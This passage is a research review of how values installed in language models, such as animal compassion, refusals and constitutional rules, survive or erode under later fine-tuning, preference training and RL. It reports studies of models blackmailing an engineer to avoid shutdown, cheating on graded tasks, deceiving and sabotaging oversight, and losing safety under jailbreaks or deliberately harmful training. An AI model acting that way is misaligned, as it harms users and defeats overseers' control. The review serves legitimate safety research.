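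The rule gives the result a careful developer could get. Many developers won't measure the value, so the tester also needs to know the range of results they might get. One way to estimate it is to take every learning rate whose new-task score is within 3 points of the best, a band Joshi and colleagues use in their own analysis, and report the highest and lowest value scores among those runs. Only two of the nine categories of older abilities that Joshi and colleagues tested were about safety, so the size of the effect on any particular value is still unknown.

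#### Who writes the answers

Most fine-tuning data is written by people or by another model, so such data is the natural default for a test. Several researchers have argued that SFT causes forgetting because the model didn't write the data, and that a model forgets much less when it trains on its own output. If they are right, a value could look fragile merely because the tester used answers that the model didn't write.

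Joshi and colleagues dispute this. They compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and then learns to match the next-token predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. SFT was competitive when they chose training settings with both learning and retention in mind. In one experiment, they trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. The model forgot much of the science when the second stage used SFT with aggressive settings, but with gentler settings it retained about as much as it did with self-distillation.

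Self-distillation did less damage over a wider range of settings, so who wrote the answers may still matter to a developer who doesn't tune carefully. Testers should compare the two kinds of data at several learning rates, because a single comparison could mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of who wrote the answers.

### Three thousand documents about animals

Two studies from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tested whether an installed value survives ordinary later training. In the first, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 3,000 synthetic memos, research abstracts and news articles in which respected institutions treat animal welfare as part of doing a job well. Many of the documents also claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals, but none told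 the model to care about animals.

They measured the result with a test they had developed, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), in a version with 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park and asks for good strategies. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marks each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it acknowledges evidence that the animals feel pain or suggests cheap ways to reduce harm. One criterion checks that the model limits its concern to things that could plausibly be sentient. The score is the average. A model that refuses to discuss the question scores badly, which avoids the common error of counting refusals as evidence of good values. Nobody has yet checked the judge's marks against those of human experts.

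For comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a second copy of the model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Ordinary examples seen | ANIMA after documents | ANIMA after question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

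The copy trained on documents began 36 points ahead of the copy trained on question–answer pairs, but this lead disappeared by 5,000 ordinary examples. That doesn't show that the value itself disappeared, because the lead is only the difference between two ways of installing it. The gap narrowed partly because the question–answer copy gained 11 points from data unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the ordinary data's different structure was responsible. They also found that the untreated base model rose from 10.2% to 17.2% or 20.4% after 5,000 ordinary examples, depending on the dataset, presumably because it got better at answering questions.

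A different comparison gives better evidence of whether the value survived. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy on documents about urban density, made in the same way as the animal documents, and then on the same 5,000 ordinary examples. It scored 44.8%, compared with 55.7% for a copy trained on the animal documents. So about 11 points of the 55.7% seem to come from what the documents said about animals.

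What share of the original gain this represents depends on the starting score, which is reported only for the base model, not for the instruction-tuned version used here. If we take 76.8% as the installed score and guess that the model started between 20% and 45%, the controlled share is between a fifth and a third. Much of the value was lost, but probably not all of it.

Another weakness of the comparison between documents and question–answer pairs is that the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million, so the documents' early lead may reflect quantity more than format. The scores are also less precise than they look. Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran the test 30 times per model and put the standard error at about 0.3 points, but repeating the same 26 questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen.

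The animal documents also raised scores on a small test of compassion for people, and the gain survived the ordinary training. The documents did not significantly change scores for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

### Helpfulness data against coding data

In the second study, described earlier, Seawell and colleagues tested whether the subject of the later data matters. They ran SFT on one copy of their midtrained model with 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general helpfulness dataset, and on another copy with 5,000 examples from Magicoder, a coding dataset. The other settings were the same.

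The researchers trained two more copies with RL on 1,500 prompts each, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They tested the SFT models on ANIMA and Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty (MORU), a broader set of moral dilemmas about people, animals and AI.

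| Later training | ANIMA, English | MORU, English only | MORU, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.2% | 58.0% | – |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% | 71.9% | 51.2% |
| RL on helpfulness | 15.4% | – | 28.0% |
| RL on coding | 30.3% | – | 25.9% |

Only 30 of the 114 questions in this version of ANIMA are in English. The coding model beat the helpfulness model on 23 of those 30 and lost on four, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 19 to 40 points, which is enough to establish a large difference. But 30 questions are too few to establish that coding did no harm, because the interval for its effect compared with no later training runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15. These intervals leave out variation between training runs, since there was one model for each condition.

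The gap remained on the 84 questions in other languages, where the coding model scored 48.6% and the helpfulness model scored 22.9%. All the later training was in English, so the gap doesn't depend on learning particular English phrases.

#### What else could lower the score

The helpfulness model may simply have become worse at answering questions. Two of the 20 answers the researchers inspected were incoherent, compared with none from the coding model. When asked whether it was acceptable to kill 10,000 microbes while drilling on one of Jupiter's moons, the helpfulness model offered to pass the user to its "bio-division". Its score on the ANIMA questions that check for misplaced concern fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding model's rose to 78%. A loss of compassion alone should not have lowered this score.

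Dolly has known quality problems, including typos and badly written answers, and many of its answers are short. ANIMA gives credit for the considerations an answer mentions, so a model that learns to write short answers will tend to lose points even if its values haven't changed. Seawell and colleagues respond that the RL runs used a different helpfulness dataset and still favoured coding.

The RL runs differed in more than their data, which weakens the comparison between them. The helpfulness run used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, and the coding run used a much larger one from Skywork. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that either the prompts or the reward models could have caused the 15-point gap. RL on coding also halved the ANIMA score, which is a more striking result. They attribute this to RL changing a model more per example than SFT does, but they checked only the SFT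 models for incoherent answers, so the RL models may have been giving some.

#### The missing control

This experiment had no control model, but the study by Brazilek and Tidmarsh can serve as a rough substitute. Its untreated base model started at 10.2% and reached 17% to 20% after ordinary SFT. If those figures applied here, the helpfulness model's retained share would be about 51% and its controlled share about a third. The two studies used different versions of ANIMA and different instruction data, so this is only a guide to the likely size of the correction.

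Coding has no such substitute, and the lack matters more there because the base model had little practice at answering questions. Coding data may have improved its answers while eroding its compassion, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The experiment also compares only two subjects, so it can't show whether coding data does unusually little damage to the installed values or helpfulness data does an unusual amount. Adding mathematics or summarising, each with its own control model, would distinguish between these explanations.

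### Why the gap on the moral test vanished

On the English-only run of MORU, the coding model led by 25.5 points. On the full set of 201 scenarios, a third each in English, Malay and Hindi, it trailed by 1.1 points. Seawell and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the language of the replies. When the prompt was in Hindi, the coding model replied in Hindi 60% of the time and the helpfulness model only 23%. Replies in Hindi scored 22 to 27 points lower than replies in English for both models, so the coding model lost points by answering in the user's language more often. Hindi replies scored lower either because the models write worse Hindi or because the judge reads it less well.

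The penalty for replying in Hindi is real but too small to explain the result. The coding model replied in Hindi 37 percentage points more often, and each Hindi reply scored about 25 points lower, which reduces its Hindi average by about 9 points. Hindi makes up a third of the test, so the overall score falls by about 3 points. Without the penalty, the coding model would have led by roughly 2 points, far less than 25.5.

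Most of the puzzle is in the English scenarios. In the multilingual run, the coding model led on those by just 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. If the lead in English had stayed at 25.5, the overall lead would have been

(25.5 − 0.8 − 5.3) / 3 ≈ 6.5 points

where −0.8 and −5.3 are the differences in Malay and Hindi. The language of the reply cannot have shrunk the English gap. Something else must have changed between the two runs, perhaps the scoring or the way the models were set up. Until someone finds out what, neither the large gap in English nor its absence elsewhere is safe to build on.

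Seawell and colleagues conclude that compassion for animals is encoded more deeply than general moral reasoning, because only the gap on ANIMA carried over to other languages. But the English results for MORU are in doubt, so this contrast can't support their conclusion. A tester who can't control the language of the reply could score English and non-English replies separately.

### Whether the two studies conflict

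One study found that the advantage of midtraining disappeared after 5,000 examples of general instructions, and the other found that the value survived later training on coding but not on general instructions. These results don't conflict. After training on general instructions, the ANIMA score fell by about 25 points in both studies, from 76.8% to 52.2% in the first and from 60.2% to 35.7% in the second. The close match is partly luck, because the studies used different models and questions.

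Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that RL aimed at general helpfulness did not lower compassion, whereas in the later study it cut the compassion score from 60.2% to 15.4%. Both studies used the OpenAssistant reward model, but the earlier one also gave the model a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and had it plan its answer first. Either difference could have protected the value, particularly since the documents had linked compassion to helpful, harmless and honest assistants, but no one has tested this.

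The studies also share authors, a model family and a judge, so their agreement on SFT is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Both used LoRA throughout. Planted triggers were easier to remove when LoRA had installed them, but de la Fuente and Conmy found that full-weight and LoRA installations survived a matched round of harmless training about equally well. So full-weight midtraining might not have made the compassion last longer.

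### Six training objectives compared

So far, the later training has mostly been plain SFT. *Objective Matters*, by Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, varied the training objective while keeping the task and settings fixed. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002. The four tasks were school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice, and training ran for between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. The researchers then sent each model harmful requests using five kinds of jailbreak, such as role-play and translation, and recorded the share that succeeded.

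The table gives that share as a percentage, averaged over all the jailbreaks and amounts of training.

| Objective | What it adds or changes | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | nothing | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | learns from pairs of answers, with unsafe ones marked as worse | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| conditional fine-tuning | puts a label for safe or unsafe before each prompt | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
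| inoculation prompting | openly asks for bad behaviour in half of the training prompts | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | combines SFT with a penalty for preferring unsafe answers | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | penalises departures from the original model's predictions | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The differences are small. On engineering, law and security, the six averages differ by at most 1.6 points, and each has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8. On mathematics, ORPO did best, SFT came second and the KL penalty did worst. These results fit poorly with the paper's summary, in which SFT and DPO make models more vulnerable and the KL penalty substantially protects them.

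With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics, all six objectives left the model about equally vulnerable. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, vulnerability was rising fastest with SFT and DPO, and ORPO had the lowest rate. Averaging over all the amounts or stopping at 50,000 tokens would hide this pattern, which is a good reason to include at least one long run.

A method can also protect earlier training by making the model learn less from the new data. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had a jailbreak rate of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%. Inoculation prompting had almost the same jailbreak rate, 9.3%, but an accuracy of 73.5%, so it looks like the better trade-off at that point.

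ORPO also had the advantage of training on unsafe answers marked as worse. This amounts to extra safety training, so the data was not quite the same for every objective. The extra data can't fully explain ORPO's result, because DPO training also included unsafe answers and gained little from them.

The objectives ranked differently on the drift in dark triad traits described earlier. ORPO and the KL penalty prevented that drift, but inoculation prompting did not, so an objective that protects refusals may give no protection to another disposition. Plain SFT is the sensible choice for a first test of an installed value, because most customers use it and it adds no protection of its own. A KL penalty or ORPO is worth trying afterwards, since a developer could adopt either if the value turns out to be fragile.

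### Similarity between old and new data

Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which later data will erode a value. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data did more damage than coding data because helpfulness draws on the same internal representations as moral judgement, while coding draws on others. They did not measure this, but it fits both the gradient-overlap account and the work on persona vectors.

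*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) tested a version of the idea for refusals, and concluded that safety fades faster when the later data resembles the original safety data. The researchers started with Llama-2 base models and about 7,700 safety examples. They ran each example through a chat model and took the internal activations at its last token. The similarity of two examples is the cosine of the angle between their activations:

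sim(x, y) = f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖)

They then trained models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later dataset, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 chosen at random. The later data was either Alpaca's general instructions or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* gives these rates of harmful answers after the later training:

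| Model and later data | All 7,700 | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 38.0% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 53.3% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar examples gave the most durable refusals in every row, by 3 to 10 points over the most similar. The amount of safety data mattered more than its dissimilarity, since using all 7,700 examples beat the best set of 5,000 by 6 to 17 points.

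The largest gap, on SAMSum with the 13B model, is probably overstated. Averaged over the later tasks, the 13B models trained on the most similar examples gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time before any later training, compared with 10.3% for the least similar, so more than half of the 10-point gap could have existed before it. The order isn't fully consistent either. When the researchers used only 1,000 safety examples for the 7B model and then trained it on Alpaca, the random set did worst, at 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the most similar set.

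Other researchers doubt that similarity is the right predictor. Springer and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that the loss of alignment depends on the task rather than on similarity. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity as one of several explanations, including safety training that affects only the first few tokens of a response and a model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior. Some harmless-looking examples reduce safety far more than others, and according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), examples that look nothing alike can affect a model in similar ways.

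The experiment on refusals also varied the safety data, but a tester usually has a finished model and wants to know which later data is risky. Answering that would require installing one value, training copies of the model on datasets at several levels of similarity until each had learned its new task equally well, and comparing the controlled shares. Until that is done, testers can use similarity scores to choose which datasets to test first, but a low score doesn't justify skipping the test.

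## Testing against later preference training and reinforcement learning

After SFT, developers usually train a model further with preference comparisons, RL or both. SFT trains the model on answers that someone else wrote, while RL trains it on its own. DPO is in between because it learns from comparisons, but usually between fixed pairs of answers that the model didn't write. These stages may strengthen an installed value, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on which answers they favor.

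### How a reward acts on a value

Suppose a fraction V of a model's answers to some prompt show the value. Those answers earn an average reward of r₁, and the others earn r₀. In a simple version of RL, one update multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is the step size. Adding up the changes for the answers that show the value gives

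ΔV = ηV(1 − V)(r₁ − r₀)

The reward supports the value if r₁ is larger than r₀, opposes it if r₁ is smaller, and is neutral if they are equal. A reward can oppose a value without anyone intending it. If a grader gives shorter farm plans higher scores, and plans that discuss the animals' treatment tend to be longer, RL will gradually train the model to leave that discussion out.

The factor V(1 − V) is 0.25 when half the answers show the value and about 0.01 when 99% do. An opposing reward therefore works slowly at first on a value the model almost always shows, because the model produces few answers without the value that the reward could reinforce. SFT can supply such answers directly.

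The formula applies only to the prompts in the RL run. A model trained on mathematics never writes about animals during the run, so the reward can't select for or against concern for them. Its answers about animals may still change through interference, as when RL on coding halved the compassion score in Seawell and colleagues' experiment.

Many RL methods also subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the model as it was before RL. If the reward is r₁ for answers that show the value and r₀ for all others, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of showing the value by e^((r₁ − r₀)/β). If a model shows the value 90% of the time before RL and doing so lowers the reward by 1 point, the best policy would show it 77% of the time with β = 1 and 6% of the time with β = 0.2. A report that a value survived RL should therefore state the size of the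 penalty.

### Preference training after SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions through both SFT and preference training. They asked each model 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", five times each. The questions covered 11 topics, with 50 questions per topic. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic.

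They report two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the averages, such as the probability of a neutral answer, between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the average comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

SFT changed models' expressed opinions a lot, and early in training. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations used to teach instruction following, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, another instruction-following dataset, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

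Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that uses a reward model and a KL penalty; DPO; and simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the original model. With two popular preference datasets, they found "minimal to no value drift" and concluded that SFT largely sets a model's values.

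Their numbers are less reassuring when compared with what SFT had added. The table gives changes in answers about immigration. The retained shares are valid only if the preference-training figures come from the same Llama model, as they appear to.

| Method | Change in neutral answers, ordinary preference data | Retained share of the 0.38 gain | Change in supporting answers, when the data prefer support |
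|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.10 | 74% | 0.00 |
| DPO | −0.12 | 68% | +0.53 |
| SimPO | −0.17 | 55% | +0.15 |

By this measure, ordinary preference data removed between a quarter and almost half of the shift that SFT had produced. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27. These changes are smaller than the largest ones from SFT, but they would matter to a developer who had installed the neutrality on purpose.

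The last column comes from an experiment on why the drift was small. The preferred and rejected answers in the popular datasets often differ in style but seldom in opinion, so Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs changed the model's opinions dramatically when the supporting answer was preferred. When the opposing answer was preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before.

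PPO still changed almost nothing. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty with a smaller β did allow more drift. Another possible explanation is that PPO learns only from the model's own answers, and a mostly neutral model gives few strongly opinionated answers to reward. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Whether a value survives preference training may therefore depend more on the data than on how robust the value is. Before the run, a tester can count how often the preferred answers and the rejected answers each show the value. If the two rates are nearly equal, the run tests whether the value survives the side effects of training, but it gives little evidence about whether the value would survive preferences that opposed it.

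### Values from pretraining documents

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) deliberately installed a disposition during pretraining, whereas the opinions in *Value Drifts* were by-products of SFT. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

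The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Both models were tested before any post-training. On questions that had matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

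Both models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the other model still chose it 9% of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 69% of it remained (the controlled share). That figure is rough because the system prompt could also have changed the gap.

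The gap between the models shrank mostly because the ordinary model improved, but the model trained on the documents also got slightly worse in several settings. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in the post-training data, whose safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking.

Scores before post-training can be a poor guide to scores after it. A model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems was worse than the ordinary model at first, at 51%, but better after both went through the same SFT and DPO. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

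The documents worked nearly as well when the researchers added them only in a final stage of about 1% of training. The model's misalignment after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included from the start. But the test was multiple choice, with an average of about 2,800 documents for each question that had any, and the post-training included no RL on reasoning tasks. The next experiments used both RL and more realistic tests.

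### Two laboratories with different results

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. One method was to train models on stories about AI systems behaving admirably and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should think and behave. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

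To find out whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a model from Anthropic's small Haiku class:

- a baseline with SFT on general chat and agent tasks;
- a version with the constitution documents and then the same SFT;
- a version with the documents and then SFT on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour;
- a version with the documents and then SFT on questions about the model's own values.

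All four versions then went through RL on tasks that rewarded harmlessness. The baseline improved, but the better-aligned versions still outperformed it on the agentic tests, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment.

The reward pushed in the same direction as the value, so the installed value was unlikely to fade, but the control model could catch up. Suppose value training raises a score from 20 to 70, and supportive RL then takes the installed model to 90 and the control model to 80. The retained share is 140%, but the controlled share is only 20%, because RL has taught the control model most of the same behaviour. Anthropic's result is useful evidence that the control model didn't catch up in this way, but it isn't evidence that the value would survive a reward that ignored or opposed it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model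 from learning to cheat where the reward encourages cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test in which the reward did not depend on the value. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) from Tice and colleagues. A second copy got the documents about misbehaving AI systems instead, and a third got neither set. All three then had SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers, but no safety training.

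On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models finished in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original work. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the documents. On seven chat tests of behaviors such as deception and sabotage of oversight, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored alike, and each did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agent tests, which included tests of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

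#### What could explain the disagreement

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| documents | Claude's own constitution, and stories about AI systems | fictional scenarios about AI systems in general |
| SFT before RL | general tasks with some harmlessness data, or data aimed at values | reasoning tasks |
| what RL rewarded | harmless behaviour | correct answers |
| result far from the documents | better-aligned versions stayed ahead | no consistent difference |

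The most obvious difference is the reward, since RL on harmlessness gives a model practice in the situations where the value matters and RL on mathematics doesn't. But a value can survive RL that doesn't reward it, and alignment scores on six of OpenAI's seven chat tests improved as the RL went on. The gaps may have closed partly because all the models were getting better.

The subject of the documents could matter as much. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a model may partly separate its own role from its expectations of AI in general. Documents about Claude address that role directly, while OpenAI's were about other systems, so their lessons may not have carried over to the model's own behaviour. SFT on good behaviour, which OpenAI deliberately left out, could help them carry over.

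The amount of text is a less likely cause, because Anthropic reduced misalignment with as few as 14 million tokens of stories. Distance from the training documents can't be the whole explanation either, since Anthropic's agentic tests were also far from its documents. The laboratories' results agree on the blackmail test. In OpenAI's version, the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents.

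It's also unclear whether OpenAI's RL removed anything. The researchers ran the chat and agent tests only after the reasoning training had begun, so they have no earlier scores for comparison. The documents may never have affected behaviour in settings so different from their content. Anthropic did measure its gains before RL. Training a model on Anthropic's documents and then applying OpenAI's RL would do much to settle the disagreement, as would training one on OpenAI's documents and then applying Anthropic's RL.

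### A stress test with two motives

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reports experiments with more control over what the later training rewards. They are set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk can follow one of two motives. The Charter motive gives each run to a qualified crew according to fairness rules, such as preferring the crew with the fewest runs that year, none of which involve price. The Coin motive picks the cheapest crew.

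Their largest model was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter and a control copy on unrelated text. After general instruction training, they used SFT to train both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the two motives led to the same choice. They then tested both on assignments in which the motives led to different choices.

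| SFT data | Charter choices after Charter documents | Charter choices in the control model |
|---|---|---|
| both motives always agree | 90% | 37% |
| 2% of examples favour Coin | 13% | 5% |

The documents clearly influenced how the model interpreted ambiguous examples, but changing 164 of the 8,192 examples removed most of that influence. The lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8, so 15% of it remained (the controlled share). Even with a billion tokens of midtraining, the model chose the Charter only 17% of the time after the same change.

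Ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed the difference. The models trained with and without the 164 examples knew the Charter equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. But the Coin examples had made the model choose the Charter's crew less often as its price rose.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the SFT examples didn't cover. Two of the Charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in those examples. Even when every example followed the Charter, the documents raised use of the two clauses only from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

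#### Replacing SFT with RL

Baines and colleagues next asked whether RL would bring out the motive as effectively as SFT had. They needed a model that could reason, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the Charter documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. They then trained the combined model with either SFT or RL on assignments where both motives led to the same answer.

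After SFT, the model trained on the documents made the Charter choice clearly more often than the control. The paper reports this lead as 34% in its main text but as 20 points (40% against 20%) in its full results. After RL without written reasoning, the lead was only 8%, and both models usually picked the cheapest crew. When the model could reason before answering, its lead was moderate before RL and slightly smaller afterwards. The model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

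A reward that accepts the same answer from both motives may still have favoured one of them. Finding the cheapest crew is probably easier than checking qualifications and then applying a series of tie-breaks, especially without written reasoning. If the model made more mistakes when it tried to follow the Charter, those attempts received less reward on average, and RL would have favoured choosing by price. SFT, by contrast, supplies the right answer whichever approach the model takes. Baines and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a tester could do so by comparing how often each approach is rewarded.

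The RL result is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from single training runs, and the control had 50 million tokens of midtraining instead of 190 million. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught a larger Gemma model a fictional version of the Python programming language. RL raised the model's use of rules it had seen only in documents to about 20%, and its use of rules it practised to above 70%. In other models, SFT had generally lowered the use of unpractised rules. So RL doesn't always suppress what a model learned from documents, though it didn't lead the model to use much of it in either experiment.

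### A value that fits only its own test

OpenAI's near and far tests produced different results, and another experiment at Anthropic shows how misleading near tests can be. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that closely resembled their agentic misalignment tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of the model declining to misbehave reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which it also reasoned about its ethical obligations reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

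Training on scenarios like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader automated assessment, so the improvement on the test may not reflect a well-installed value. A dataset much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also led to better results on the broader assessment.

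If a developer installed a value using the near-copies, the model's score on prompts similar to those could stay the same through RL even though the model lacked the value almost everywhere else. The tester therefore has to run held-out tests both before and after RL.

### Varying the reward while keeping the value fixed

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) come closest to a full test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules. Three required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which are easy to measure because the original model lacks them. The training combined synthetic documents, SFT and RL that rewarded following the constitution.

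They then used RL to reward breaking a rule by answering one form of harmful request. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that form, and the models with the constitution did so for about 60%. By 120 steps, the original model had reached 92% and the others 85% to 91%. Continuing to reward following the constitution on the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't stop it.

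Even the early delay had little to do with the rule against harm. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on a constitution without that rule, and after 60 steps it gave harmful answers 59% of the time, about the same as the models that had the rule. Something else about the value training must have slowed the RL. Without that extra model, the rule itself would have seemed to cause the delay.

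More of the installed values survived in behaviour that the RL did not reward. A separate run used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The models with the constitution still learned to cheat on code, but on written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. The run on harmful requests made the original model lie more on an honesty test but barely changed the others.

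The two arbitrary preferences also fared differently. The preference for America often faded, even under RL that didn't oppose the constitution or that continued to reward it. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted. Testing only one preference would therefore have been a poor way to judge how durable the whole constitution was. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have seen values persist because the RL in those studies didn't reward the opposite behaviour. Their own evidence comes from one 20-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA throughout.

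A more systematic version would start every run from the same installed model and change only the reward. For concern for animals, the RL could ask for plans for farms, kitchens and laboratories, with the reward

r = q + λv

where q is a grade for the plan's quality, v is 1 if the plan shows the value and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the direction of the pressure. A positive λ supports the value and a negative one opposes it. For the neutral run, λ is 0, but the tester should first check on a sample of plans that those showing the value don't already earn higher or lower grades. If they do, adjusting λ can cancel the difference.

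| Reward | Main threat to the value | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| supportive | the control model catches up | the installed and control models after RL |
| neutral | side effects of learning the task | each model before and after RL |
| opposing | RL replaces the behaviour | the steps each model takes to lose half its gain, and what remains on far tests |

An RL run on mathematics or coding, where the value never comes up, is worth adding because developers do a lot of this kind of RL.

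Testing each reward requires at least three models: the installed model, the starting model, and one given the same amount of training on an unrelated value. Without the third, researchers could mistake a general effect of extra training for durability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), models trained with RL on beneficial traits resisted later harmful data better than a version from before the RL, but this comparison doesn't show whether the traits or the RL itself made the difference.

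The tester would score every model before the RL and at checkpoints during it, using three sets of prompts: questions like those in the value training, conversations on new subjects, and simulated tasks with tools. The KL penalty and the number of steps should be the same in every run. Three models, three rewards and three seeds require 27 RL runs, so it makes sense to begin with a small model. The opposing runs should continue until the scores level off, because an early advantage can disappear, as it did in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment.

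## Testing against later training on harmful data

A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contract questions doesn't care whether the model keeps its concern for animals. Someone who wants that concern gone will choose the data, the method and the stopping point to remove it, and can try several runs and keep the one that worked. Against such a person, the tester needs the worst case instead of an average, meaning the lowest value score that a trainer could reach with given resources:

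W(B) = min S2(a), over all training runs a with cost(a) ≤ B and G(a) ≥ g

B is the budget (in steps, examples or money), G(a) is the model's general ability after run a, and g is the lowest ability at which the model would still be useful to the trainer.

No tester can try every run, so the lowest score found is only an upper bound on W. One successful run shows that a value is fragile at that budget, but however many runs fail, another tester might have succeeded.

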